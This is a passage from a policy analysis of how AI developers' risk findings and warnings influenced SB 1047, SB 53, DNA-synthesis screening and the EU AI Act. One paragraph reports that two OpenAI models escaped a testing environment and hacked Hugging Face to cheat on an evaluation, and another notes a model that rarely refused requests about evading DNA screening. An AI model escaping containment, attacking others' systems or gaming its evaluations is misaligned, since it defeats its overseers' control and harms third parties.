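3. In August, Lofgren cited their paper against SB 1047.
4. Two weeks later, OpenAI cited Lofgren's letter in its own letter against the bill.

The connection from OpenAI's trial to a university paper, to a member of Congress and back to OpenAI is weaker than it looks. Lofgren did not mention the trial, and Kapoor and colleagues' review of misuse studies would have supported her without the footnote. OpenAI cited Lofgren on the danger that companies would leave California, and did not repeat her claim about evidence.

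"Little scientific evidence" was a defensible description of the research in mid-2024. But Kapoor and colleagues had studied open models, while Lofgren wrote about advanced models in general. She also wrote of evidence of *harm*, which is different from evidence of risk. Supporters of a law meant to prevent the first catastrophe of its kind have no earlier catastrophe to cite.

Lofgren's second citation departed further from its source than her first. She allowed that the risks of releasing dangerous models openly might justify the bill's precautions, then wrote that "current evidence suggests otherwise" and cited NTIA's July report on open weights. But NTIA had found the evidence insufficient either way. It had also proposed pre-release testing criteria and audits, which are closer to SB 1047's testing duties than to an argument against them. Lofgren did not use NTIA's unsupported sentence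 that no current model offered uplift, though it was the more obvious choice for arguing that the risk was low.

In the rest of her letter, which did not depend on either source, she argued that developers would stop releasing open models if they could be liable for other people's misuse, that companies might leave the state, and that the standards needed to carry out the bill did not exist.

On 15 August, Lofgren and seven other California Democrats in the House asked Newsom to veto the bill if it reached him. The others were Anna Eshoo, Ro Khanna, Scott Peters, Tony Cárdenas, Ami Bera, Nanette Barragán and Lou Correa. The passages of their letter quoted in Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California’s AI bill* closely follow Lofgren's earlier letter. The eight members wrote that methods for understanding and reducing AI risks were "still in their infancy", and that the bill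 concentrated on extreme and hypothetical scenarios while largely ignoring disinformation and deepfakes. They said it carried risks for California's economy "with very little public safety benefit".

Four days later, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) wrote to Robert Rivas, the Speaker of the Assembly, about the amended bill. They credited Wiener with great improvements but found "simply a lack of evidentiary basis" for such a restrictive law. They based this on the poor state of standards, benchmarks and evaluations, and on disagreements among researchers over definitions. Their sources included congressional testimony by the linguist Emily Bender and a statistical critique of claims that language models suddenly gain new abilities, but no test of whether a model helps somebody make a weapon.

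They made a different and, in one respect, better argument about weapons. They wanted federal rules on the physical tools an attacker needs, which would work whether or not a chatbot supplied the information. They added that a California law could not stop someone from releasing a modified open model in another state. Wiener had answered a similar point from Lofgren by saying that the bill applied to any company doing business in California, wherever it was based. That covers the large developers but not someone outside those companies who modifies their models and publishes the result.

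Lofgren and Eshoo also praised the bill's new public reporting requirements, which they thought would improve transparency about frontier systems "and their true risks". If reporting would reveal those risks, the shortage of evidence was a reason to keep the requirements. The shortage was a stronger argument against the liability and shutdown provisions, which would have imposed larger costs before anyone knew how dangerous the models were.

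### Objections that did not depend on low risk

Most opponents could have made the same case even if OpenAI's trial had found a large uplift. Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm with investments in nearly 100 AI developers, sent Wiener a letter on 2 August objecting to the bill's cost, vague wording, criminal penalties and burden on start-ups. It argued that the bill violated the US Constitution by interfering with commerce between states. It also said the law would bring "little marginal benefit" because existing statutes already make it a crime to build weapons of mass destruction or carry out large cyberattacks. Those statutes punish attackers but don't require a developer to find out whether its model would help an attacker.

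Some of the firm's claims about the bill's scope were wrong. It said that at least three existing models exceeded the bill's threshold of 3 × 10²⁵ operations, but that threshold applied to the computing power used to fine-tune a model the bill already covered, and no existing model was large enough to be covered. The firm's objection to the bill's certifications deserved more attention. It predicted that lawyers would advise companies to list every conceivable risk, which would make the documents less informative. A legal duty could in that way produce cautious statements that are no more useful than voluntary assurances.

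In a June letter to Wiener, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*, Meta objected that there were "no existing benchmarks" for the safety testing the bill envisaged. It had made much the same argument to NTIA in March. A month after writing to Wiener, Meta again acted inconsistently with that argument by using its own tests of Llama 3.1 to reassure the public. In its defence, a company can reasonably run tests that it would not want written into law, since a flawed internal test doesn't expose it to a penalty.

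Google predicted that the bill would make California one of the world's "least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024) wrote to Wiener about the bill's effects on open-source developers. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) said the bill was premature and duplicated federal work. It cited its own comment to NTIA on the benefits of open models and said it shared many of Lofgren's and Khanna's concerns. In September, the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked Newsom to veto the bill, arguing that it demanded "unrealistic guarantees" and imposed liability regardless of fault. It agreed that regulatory efforts to promote AI safety were critical.

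OpenAI had the most directly relevant study but did not mention it. In its letter of 21 August, OpenAI (2024) argued that Congress and federal agencies should regulate frontier models, because CBRN risks affect national security and federal agencies have the expertise to manage them. It also warned that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of the state. Wiener replied that the company "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024).

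This omission makes sense because OpenAI wanted national security agencies to handle the risk, and so had to treat it as serious. Saying that GPT-4 gave at most a mild uplift would have weakened the case for federal control. OpenAI may also have thought, correctly, that a trial of GPT-4 had little to do with a bill about much larger models.

The most direct claim that the danger wasn't real came from a coalition of eight groups that included NetChoice (2024), a technology trade association, and the R Street Institute, a think tank. They called the bill's harms "entirely theoretical" and observed that nobody had used a foundation model (a large general-purpose AI model) to cause mass casualties. They also cited a news release about "the latest independent academic research", which they said showed that language models can't learn independently or acquire new skills and so pose no existential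 threat. This low-risk finding came from academics rather than an AI developer, and it didn't rule out harm from people misusing a model. A model that can't learn independently could still explain to a person how to make a chemical weapon, and the bill's definition of critical harm began with weapons of that kind.

### Developers' warnings as evidence for the bill

Supporters also cited developers, but to argue for the bill. Wiener (2024) replied to Lofgren in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, rejecting the word "hypothetical" and writing that the makers of the most advanced models had acknowledged the risks. He cited OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 and the 2023 Senate testimony of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to show that both companies had identified CBRN capabilities as a potential threat from their models.

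Wiener's sentence was accurate but modest, since a developer can name a threat to watch for without having measured it. He left out OpenAI's later trial, which had tried to measure the threat and reported an inconclusive result, so his use of the company's publications was also selective. His other evidence was mostly expert opinion from news reports, including a specialist who had tested a model and said such tools had "gone from absolute crap a year ago to being quite good".

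An admission of danger still deserves more weight than a reassurance from the same company, because it goes against the company's commercial interest. But the difference is limited, because a warning can also make a product sound powerful, and a company that expects regulation may prefer to help write it.

Wiener's second argument did not depend on any finding about current models. He described the core of the bill as a requirement that the largest companies perform the safety evaluations they had already promised. He wrote that legislators would never pass anything if they waited until standards were completely clear.

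In *Setting the Record Straight*, Gandhi made the same case to the House Democrats on behalf of Encode Justice, a youth advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill. He wrote that the idea of waiting for "perfect information about risk" before reducing it "simply does not hold water". He reasoned that models behave in unexpected ways and keep becoming more powerful, so developers should take reasonable care to test them before release.

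Gandhi overstated his opponents' position, since they had asked for working standards and better evidence, not perfect information. He also claimed that AI systems had already "provided practical assistance with acquiring biological weapons". The controlled trials available in 2024 could not establish that, because they had measured the quality of written answers and plans. His argument for testing is sound without the claim. Uncertainty about what a model can do is a weak reason to oppose required testing, but a better reason to oppose heavy penalties or a ban on release.

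After the August amendments, Anthropic gave the bill's supporters their most useful statement. In its second letter to Newsom, dated 21 August, Anthropic (2024) said the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. It said its work with biodefence and cybersecurity experts showed a trend towards serious misuse, perhaps within one to three years. It expected that companies like itself could comply.

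The first benefit of SB 1047 that Anthropic listed to the governor was that it would make developers' assurances more reliable. Anthropic wrote that nothing prevented companies from making misleading statements about their safety protocols or "the results of the tests they have conducted". The public and lawmakers had no way to verify those results, including Anthropic's own. The bill would have let companies choose the details of their protocols but required them to be honest about what they did and found.

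### Newsom's veto message

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to the bill's size threshold, its rules that ignored how people would use a model, and its lack of empirical grounding. He also expressed concern for innovation throughout the message, and began by noting that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

Newsom wrote most about the bill's threshold, which covered only the largest and most expensive models. He said this could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous or more so. SIIA and the other trade associations had made a similar argument in their May letter, saying that smaller models can present much greater risks than large ones. This is the reverse of a low-risk argument, since Newsom objected that the bill would miss some of the danger.

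The complaint was partly fair. The June amendments had created a way to change the computing threshold by regulation, but only the legislature could lower the $100 million floor, so a dangerous model that cost less would have stayed outside the law. But if a bill covers too few models, that is normally a reason to extend it, and the veto left the large models uncovered as well.

Newsom's second objection was that the bill ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. He said it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large model. Wiener's bill would have made the developer test the model once, before anybody knew all its uses, while Newsom wanted rules that depended more on how the model was used. Test results could not settle that disagreement, whether or not they showed a risk.

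Low-risk findings could have mattered most to the third objection. Newsom would not accept a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", and said that any California approach must rest on "empirical evidence and science". The House Democrats may also have influenced his wording. Lofgren's letter to Wiener supported governance "to guard against demonstrable risks to public safety", and Newsom used the same eight words to describe the purpose of federal guidance then in preparation. The match could be a coincidence, or both offices could have used the same source, but their arguments were also similar.

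If Newsom took anything from Lofgren, it was the demand for evidence. He cited no trial, system card or academic study, and he did not claim that the risk was low. "To those who say there's no problem here to solve," he wrote, "I disagree." He also agreed with Wiener that the state should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. In any case, a trajectory analysis would have to forecast what future models can do. A null result about one past model helps very little with that, and the tests that SB 1047 required would have helped more.

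Newsom rejected OpenAI's main argument in the same passage. He disagreed with those who said California had no role in regulating the technology's national security implications, and thought a state-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act. His stated reasoning therefore relied little on federal primacy, although he cited the US AI Safety Institute's work as a model of evidence-based guidance.

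Low-risk findings arguably helped indirectly, but OpenAI's reassuring study added very little. If published trials had shown that chatbots greatly improved people's ability to plan an attack, Newsom would have found it harder to ask for more evidence, and Lofgren could not have written that there was little. Still, both politicians could have written almost the same sentences if OpenAI had never run its trial, because there would have been no alarming result then either.

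A veto message is also a public justification, and it may omit reasons that mattered more. In May, before any of the August letters, Newsom voiced concern about overregulation, telling an audience that California could put itself "in a perilous position" by chasing "a shiny object", The Markup reported. By the time he vetoed the bill, large companies, investors and prominent members of his own party had asked him to stop it. Concern for the state's most valuable industry explains the veto at least as well as any view about evidence.

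Lofgren welcomed the veto in the House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024) and repeated that any framework for AI risk should rest on "empirical data". The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection later also read the veto message as acknowledging the risks while stressing the problem of evidence. Roll Call quotes Wiener as saying that the companies now faced "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers" and that voluntary commitments "are not enforceable".

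After Newsom vetoed SB 1047, developers could go on publishing their own test results with no duty under the bill to let an auditor check them. But on the day of the veto, the Office of the Governor of California (2024) announced that he had ordered state agencies to expand their assessment of the risks from potential catastrophic events.

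## California in 2025: developers' warnings and SB 53

When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked for more evidence about where AI capabilities were heading. Within nine months, developers had supplied some. Anthropic said it could no longer rule out that its best model would seriously help novices make weapons, and OpenAI warned that its models would soon reach that level. In September 2025, California enacted a narrower law, SB 53.

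### Anthropic's decision on Claude Opus 4

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections than it had applied to any earlier model. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling more dangerous models, requires safeguards called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) for any model that can significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons and use them.

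Anthropic did not say that Opus 4 had reached the threshold. It wrote in *Activating ASL3 protections* that it had "not yet determined" whether the model needed the safeguards, and that it might remove them if it found that the model didn't. It had concluded that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need them. When it launched Opus 4, it also released Claude Sonnet 4 under the lower standard.

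The policy also requires the stricter standard for a model that Anthropic has not shown to be sufficiently far below the threshold. As in an equivalence test, the reassuring claim is the one that must be proven, so growing uncertainty is enough to trigger the safeguards. Anthropic presented its decision as voluntary caution, but the policy's wording may have left it little choice.

Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) gives the evidence behind the decision. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of laboratory troubleshooting questions from SecureBio, Claude models went from scoring below leading experts to scoring comfortably above them within a year. Anthropic also ran controlled trials in which people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and the other also had Claude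 with its safeguards removed. Biodefence experts graded the plans. People with Claude 4 models, especially Opus 4, scored much higher than the internet-only group, and their plans had substantially fewer critical failures. Meta's earlier study of Llama 3.1 also compared written plans, but found no significant uplift.

Anthropic also saw no sign of uplift in a 2024 pilot in which eight people carried out basic laboratory procedures, some with Claude and some with only the internet. The company wrote that the pilot was very small and did not provide strong evidence either way, rather than citing it as reassurance. All the participants did surprisingly well, including those without Claude, which left little room for a chatbot to help. Anthropic took this as a hint that tacit knowledge might be less of an obstacle than many people thought. It was also co-sponsoring a larger laboratory study through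 the Frontier Model Forum, one of the funders of Active Site's trial.

Anthropic still gave an assurance about Opus 4, but it now argued that its safeguards made the model acceptable to release. These included classifiers that screen inputs and outputs for CBRN content, and more than 100 security controls to prevent theft of the weights. Outsiders can't easily check a company's internal security, although they can run a public benchmark themselves. Anthropic did pay outsiders to look for ways around the classifiers.

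### OpenAI's warning

In June 2025, OpenAI said that its coming models would probably reach the "High" level of biological risk in its own policy. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, expected some of o3's successors to reach that level, according to Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent*. He was more worried about novices reproducing known threats than about entirely new ones, and said that safeguards would need "near perfection".

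In July, OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as "High" in biology and chemistry, the first time it had given a product that rating. Eighteen months earlier, it had described GPT-4 as providing "at most a mild uplift".

Developers can use warnings to argue for policies other than safety rules. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, told Axios that the models' growing power showed why a US-led build-out of AI infrastructure was important.

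### Whether the tests measured real risk

In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (2025), Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI, a research group, examined how eight developers tested for biological risk. They concluded that the tests were not strong evidence that chatbots could enable amateurs to make biological weapons, but they still thought Anthropic's precautions were largely justified.

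These conclusions are compatible because a low score is stronger evidence of safety than a high score is of danger. If a model can't answer questions about growing a virus, it probably can't help a novice much. If it answers them well, it might help, but the novice still needs equipment, materials and manual skill. Models had come close to the maximum score on most of the public benchmarks, so those tests could no longer provide reassurance, but they didn't prove danger either. The Virology Capabilities Test was more informative because its questions targeted practical knowledge. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities.

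Ho and Berg also found that developers disclosed too little about their other tests for readers to interpret them. In the planning trial for Opus 4, people with only the internet scored 25%. Anthropic had set five times the internet-only score, or 125%, as its sign of "significant additional risk". If scores could not exceed 100%, even a perfect plan would have fallen short of that threshold. Anthropic had not published the range of possible scores, so Ho and Berg could raise this possibility but not confirm it.

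Ho and Berg pointed out that developers have an incentive to test too little or underreport what they find, because worrying results bring extra work and delay. Anthropic reported ten biological evaluations for Opus 4, while OpenAI reported four for o3 and o4-mini. Ho and Berg knew of no statement from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek on whether they had done any. A company that tests carefully can therefore look more dangerous than one that publishes nothing.

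Anthropic's trial gave positive evidence of uplift in planning, but whether its models would help someone carry out an attack remained unknown. "We can't rule it out" is easy to misread as "it is dangerous", just as readers of the 2024 trials had taken "inconclusive" to mean "no effect".

### From system cards to a state report

After the veto, Newsom requested a report on governing frontier AI from Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Their Joint California Policy Working Group published a draft in March 2025 and the final version on 17 June. The report's lead writers were Rishi Bommasani, who had co-written the 2024 paper on marginal risk, and Scott Singer.

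In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) wrote that evidence of CBRN risk from novices and of loss of control had grown since the veto, and even since their March draft. Their main source was the developers: "Frontier AI companies' own reporting reveals concerning capability jumps across threat categories." They cited four companies' models or documents in ways that differ a good deal:

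| Developer's report | What the developer said | Status of the model at the time |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, February 2025 | "Medium" risk for CBRN, cybersecurity and autonomy | Below "High" |
| Anthropic, February 2025 | "Substantial probability" that its next model might need ASL-3 | ASL-3 not needed |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Models "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices | Below "High" |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Could not rule out the need for ASL-3 | ASL-3 applied as a precaution |
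| Google, on Gemini 2.5 Pro | Early-warning threshold for cyberattacks passed | Main threshold not reached |

The fourth company was DeepSeek. Bommasani and colleagues cited its R1 model as a sign that reaching a given level of performance now took less computing power, not for any report on risk.

In four of the five system cards in the table, the developer had judged that its model was below the relevant threshold. A reader in 2024 might have quoted such a card as evidence of low risk. The working group instead looked at the trend across successive cards, which was closer to the "trajectory analysis" Newsom had asked for in his veto message.

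The working group's summary is still a little too strong in places. The group wrote that o3 "outperforms 94% of expert virologists" without mentioning that the comparison came from a written test. By Ho and Berg's reasoning, the system cards showed that capability had grown, but the effect on the likelihood of an attack was much less clear. The group acknowledged this elsewhere by placing AI-enabled biological attacks among the risks with "unclear but growing evidence".

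The working group also told policymakers to focus on marginal risk, measured against earlier technologies such as search engines. In 2024, Lofgren had used the paper that set out this framework to argue that there was too little evidence for SB 1047. The working group instead treated inconclusive evidence as a reason to require companies to produce more of it, through disclosure, incident reporting, and access for outside researchers. It summarised its approach as "trust but verify" and did not endorse a particular bill.

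Senator Wiener used the report to support SB 53. After the legislature passed the bill, his office issued a release, *What They Are Saying*, that quoted the report's sentence about companies' "own reporting" and inserted the names of OpenAI and Anthropic. The legislature also cited the report in the law's findings, as reflecting advances in capabilities "that could pose potential catastrophic risk".

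The link between developers' system cards and SB 53 is much better documented than the link between OpenAI's GPT-4 trial and Lofgren's letter. The working group cited the developers' documents, and the legislature cited the working group's report as a reason for acting.

### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Most of its duties fall only on "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), contains five main duties:

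- **Frameworks.** A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including its capability thresholds and safeguards, and comply with it.
- **Transparency reports.** When it releases a new frontier model, it must summarise its risk assessments, their results and the involvement of outside evaluators. A system card can serve as this report.
- **Incident reports.** Any frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the state Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours.
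- **Summaries of internal risk.** A large developer must send the same office regular summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. These are confidential.
- **Honesty.** A developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models. A statement made in good faith that was reasonable in the circumstances is exempt.

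The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The definition excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible in a similar form from a source "other than a foundation model". That phrase closed a gap that the Assembly's privacy committee had noticed in a similar exclusion in SB 1047.

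SB 53 requires large developers to publish assurances that were previously voluntary, and they can face a penalty for dishonest ones. But each developer still sets its own thresholds and chooses its own tests, and an assurance that turns out to be wrong is lawful if it was honest and reasonable.

### What legislators removed

In September, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) listed 13 ways in which legislators had narrowed the July version of SB 53 "to address opposition concerns", and called the result "very light-touch".

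| Provision | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53 after the July amendments | SB 53 as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release of an unreasonably dangerous model | Forbidden | Developer explains its decision | No specific rule |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Developer discloses whether it has it | No specific rule |
| Independent audits | Required | Annual, from 2030 | None |
| Revenue above which full duties apply | None; scope depended on training cost | $100 million | $500 million |
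| Maximum penalty | A share of the model's training cost | $10 million | $1 million |

Some less prominent cuts also reduced outside scrutiny. The July text would have required a developer to report how long outside testers had access to a model before release, what limits it had placed on their work and on what they could disclose, and how far outsiders could reproduce its assessments. The enacted law requires only "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". That wording can leave out conditions such as the restricted scope and nondisclosure agreement in METR's review of gpt-oss.

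Legislators also moved the assessments of internal use from public reports to confidential summaries, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and limited several kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm.

### Did the warnings or the lighter demands matter more?

The legislature had passed SB 1047 easily, so the main change between 2024 and 2025 was the governor's decision. In *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message*, Newsom (2025) called the working group's report a "roadmap" and said that SB 53 built on it. He named no developer or system card, so as far as the message shows, the warnings reached him through the report he had commissioned.

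SB 53 began the year as a bill about public computing and whistleblowers. On 9 July, three weeks after the working group's final report, Wiener announced amendments adding the transparency duties. Encode AI (2025), one of the bill's sponsors, described the amendments as drawing on the group's recommendations. The Senate had passed SB 53 by 37–0 before those amendments, so that vote isn't evidence that senators unanimously supported them.

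But the bill became weaker as the warnings accumulated, which suggests that they were not the main force behind it. In July, OpenAI gave a product its first "High" rating, withdrawing a low-risk finding. Even so, by September legislators had dropped the audits and cut the maximum penalty by nine-tenths.

SB 53's lighter demands explain more of the industry's response. Wiener's office stressed that the bill codified commitments Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already made, and that it created no new liability for harm. Anthropic, which had earlier said that many recommendations in the working group's draft matched its existing practices, supported the bill. But OpenAI lobbied against it, and several trade associations still wanted changes in September, though the committee noted that some groups might not have had time to update their positions.

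National politics also helped SB 53. In early July, the US Senate dropped a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which would have blocked a bill like it. Newsom cited the lack of a federal framework as a reason for California to provide a model for others.

Most likely, the warnings helped put frontier safety back on the agenda and gave legislators an official reason to act, while the bill's modest requirements made it acceptable to the governor. Newsom might have signed a disclosure law without any warnings, since he had already said in his SB 1047 veto message that safety protocols must be adopted. The warnings probably would not have persuaded him to sign SB 1047 unchanged, because he objected mainly to its design.

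### The first year under the law

SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and within weeks the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first public allegation of a violation. It concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI had rated "High" for cybersecurity risk. The group said that OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards against the model deceiving or sabotaging its developer, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

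OpenAI replied that the safeguards were needed only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the company called its framework's wording "ambiguous" and said that this model lacked such autonomy. OpenAI based that finding on proxy tests and the judgement of internal experts, and acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

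Here, a low-risk finding could remove a legal duty. SB 53 requires a developer to follow its own framework, and under OpenAI's interpretation, the framework's safeguards did not apply because OpenAI had found too little autonomy in the model. OpenAI wrote the framework, interpreted it and tested the model against it. SB 53 does not require an independent auditor to check those steps, and even the July version of the bill would not have required one until 2030. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, thought the alleged breach especially embarrassing because the law requires so little of companies: "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice and communicate honestly about it". The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

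In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped a secure testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts open models. They were reportedly looking for information that would let them cheat on an internal evaluation. OpenAI disclosed the attack, but SB 53 may not have required it to report such an incident. Under the enacted definition, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The July 2025 text had also covered financial or property damage. OpenAI might still have had to report the attack under a separate category, for models that deceive their developer to get round its controls, but only if the episode showed a materially increased catastrophic risk.

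In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law it had lobbied against. It wanted the law to make developers monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and meet stronger cybersecurity requirements. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, quoted Darren Kimura, chief executive of AI Squared. Kimura said the costs could create a "moat" protecting OpenAI from smaller rivals, though he also thought the protections might be necessary. That advantage would matter less if the new duties kept the $500 million revenue threshold, which exempts most start-ups.

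In late September, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued the company in November. The department's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) alleges that OpenAI "misled and endangered the public" by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reported that the suit also calls the company a public nuisance and accuses it of making deceptive safety claims.

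The lawsuit shows that a developer's safety statements can come under outside scrutiny, although the allegations are not yet findings. It is weaker evidence that SB 53 works, because public nuisance is a much older legal claim than the 2025 law, and the investigation followed an attack on another company rather than a discrepancy found in a transparency report.

### Controls on synthetic DNA

Some developers that warned about biological risk also supported controls outside the AI industry. A person who wants to build a virus from its genetic sequence can order synthetic DNA from a commercial supplier. Many suppliers already screen orders voluntarily, checking each one for dangerous sequences and confirming that the customer is legitimate. In September 2025, Anthropic welcomed federal plans to strengthen this screening and also supported publishing safety frameworks and test results.

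In June 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, along with Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, signed an open letter asking Congress to require screening and recordkeeping for nucleic acid synthesis. The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank that helped organise the letter, published the text in *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Other signatories included executives of DNA suppliers; Tristan Harris, who had confronted Zuckerberg over Llama 2; and Sayash Kapoor, lead author on the marginal-risk paper.

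People who disagreed about AI could sign the letter because its request did not require them to agree. The letter describes the evidence on present-day threats as "genuinely mixed", but says there is a "real possibility" that the knowledge barriers to biological weapons will erode. Headlines stated the risk less carefully. *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) described the executives as warning that AI was making it "too easy" to create bioweapons. Three weeks later, Senator Ossoff's office (2026) released his letter to the White House science office, which quoted the "real possibility" passage and raised concerns about synthetic DNA. The companies' warning had again reached a policymaker, this time in support of a rule for a different industry.

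The 2026 letter contains no requests about AI models, so critics could reasonably suspect that developers prefer a rule whose costs fall mainly on DNA suppliers. Lofgren and Eshoo had already argued against rules on models in 2024 by offering controls on physical tools as a better approach than SB 1047. But the letter doesn't contain that argument, and its signatories' other positions count against the suspicion. Anthropic had supported SB 53, and OpenAI asked California to strengthen it two months after signing the letter.

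Rules for DNA screening and rules for AI developers each cover gaps in the other. Screening works whichever model an attacker uses, including an open-weight model that nobody can recall, and it would be useful even if chatbots gave no uplift. But it does nothing about chemical weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control, and the Hugging Face attack involved no biology. Screening also depends partly on how models behave. In SecureBio's tests, an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely refused requests about evading screening. A law that covered only DNA suppliers would leave it to the developer to find and fix that problem.

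## The EU AI Act: exemptions that rest on a developer's own case

California's legislators removed the exemption that developers could have claimed by finding their own models safe, but the EU has kept two similar provisions. The AI Act, published in July 2024, lets the developer of a very large model argue to the European Commission that the model poses no systemic risk. A voluntary code of practice from 2025 reduces a developer's duties for a model that is no riskier than an earlier one. OpenAI had asked for a different exemption in 2022, while the Act was still a draft.

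### OpenAI's 2022 paper

The Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI systems mainly by use. Systems for tasks such as hiring or marking exams were "high-risk" and faced strict duties on transparency, traceability and human oversight. General-purpose models didn't fit this scheme well, because a customer could use the same model to summarise a novel or to screen job applicants. In June 2022, France, which then chaired the Council of national governments, proposed text to cover these models.

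OpenAI responded in September with its *White Paper on the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act*, which it sent to Commission and Council officials. "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system," OpenAI wrote, though it accepted that customers could use the model for high-risk purposes. The paper became public in June 2023 through Perrigo's (2023) TIME article, *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*.

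The sentence about GPT-3 concerned a legal category, and OpenAI supported it by citing its own precautions, not a test or baseline. Customers could use GPT-3 only through OpenAI's servers, so the company could review sign-ups, forbid certain uses and stop repeated abuse. That argument would not have covered an open-weight model, which people can run without the developer's servers.

The French draft already exempted providers (the Act's term for companies that put a model on the EU market) whose instructions ruled out high-risk uses, unless they had "sufficient reasons to consider that the system may be misused". OpenAI objected that this condition would encourage companies not to look for misuse. The objection was a good one, and Ho and Berg later found a similar incentive in voluntary testing. OpenAI proposed to exempt any provider that excluded high-risk uses, periodically assessed possible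 misuse and took reasonable measures against it. It did not propose that anyone judge whether the assessments and measures were good enough. Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now summarised OpenAI's paper for TIME as "trust us to self-regulate".

OpenAI got much of what it wanted, but not that exemption:

| OpenAI's request in 2022 | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Don't treat general-purpose models as high-risk by default | Legislators gave these models their own chapter, with separate duties |
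| Exempt providers that exclude high-risk uses, assess misuse and take precautions | Precautions do not exempt a model from the systemic-risk rules |
| Rely on labelling rules instead of classing text and image generators as high-risk | Parliament left out the high-risk amendment, and the Act requires labelling |
| Don't treat help with writing job adverts or exam questions as high-risk | Legislators added an exemption for systems with no material effect on decisions |

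Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights told TIME that OpenAI "got what they asked for" in the amendment on text and image generators. The outcome doesn't show that legislators acted because OpenAI asked. The French draft contained an exemption before OpenAI wrote its paper, and OpenAI says that policymakers had requested its views. Google and Microsoft had also argued that the strictest duties should fall on companies that apply a model to a high-risk use, not on those that build it.

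Governments also argued against binding rules. In October 2022, the US government told the EU that imposing the Act's risk-management duties on every general-purpose provider would be "very burdensome, technically difficult and in some cases impossible", according to Open Future's *US government AI Act non-paper argues against obligations on GPAI providers* (2022). In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy jointly proposed codes of conduct instead of binding rules for the models themselves. Their votes in the Council gave them far more influence than a company could gain by publishing a white paper. These arguments did not depend on any test of what GPT-3 could do.

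By then, the debate had also moved on from GPT-3. OpenAI released ChatGPT two months after sending its paper. ChatGPT's popularity surprised EU legislators, according to *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024). In March 2023, OpenAI demonstrated ChatGPT's safety features to Commission officials and told them that it could make a model refuse to explain how to create dangerous substances. Perrigo pointed out that researchers had already found ways around such refusals.

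### How a provider can contest systemic risk

In the final Act, the strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". This means risks that are specific to the most advanced capabilities and could cause serious, large-scale harm. Providers of these models must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

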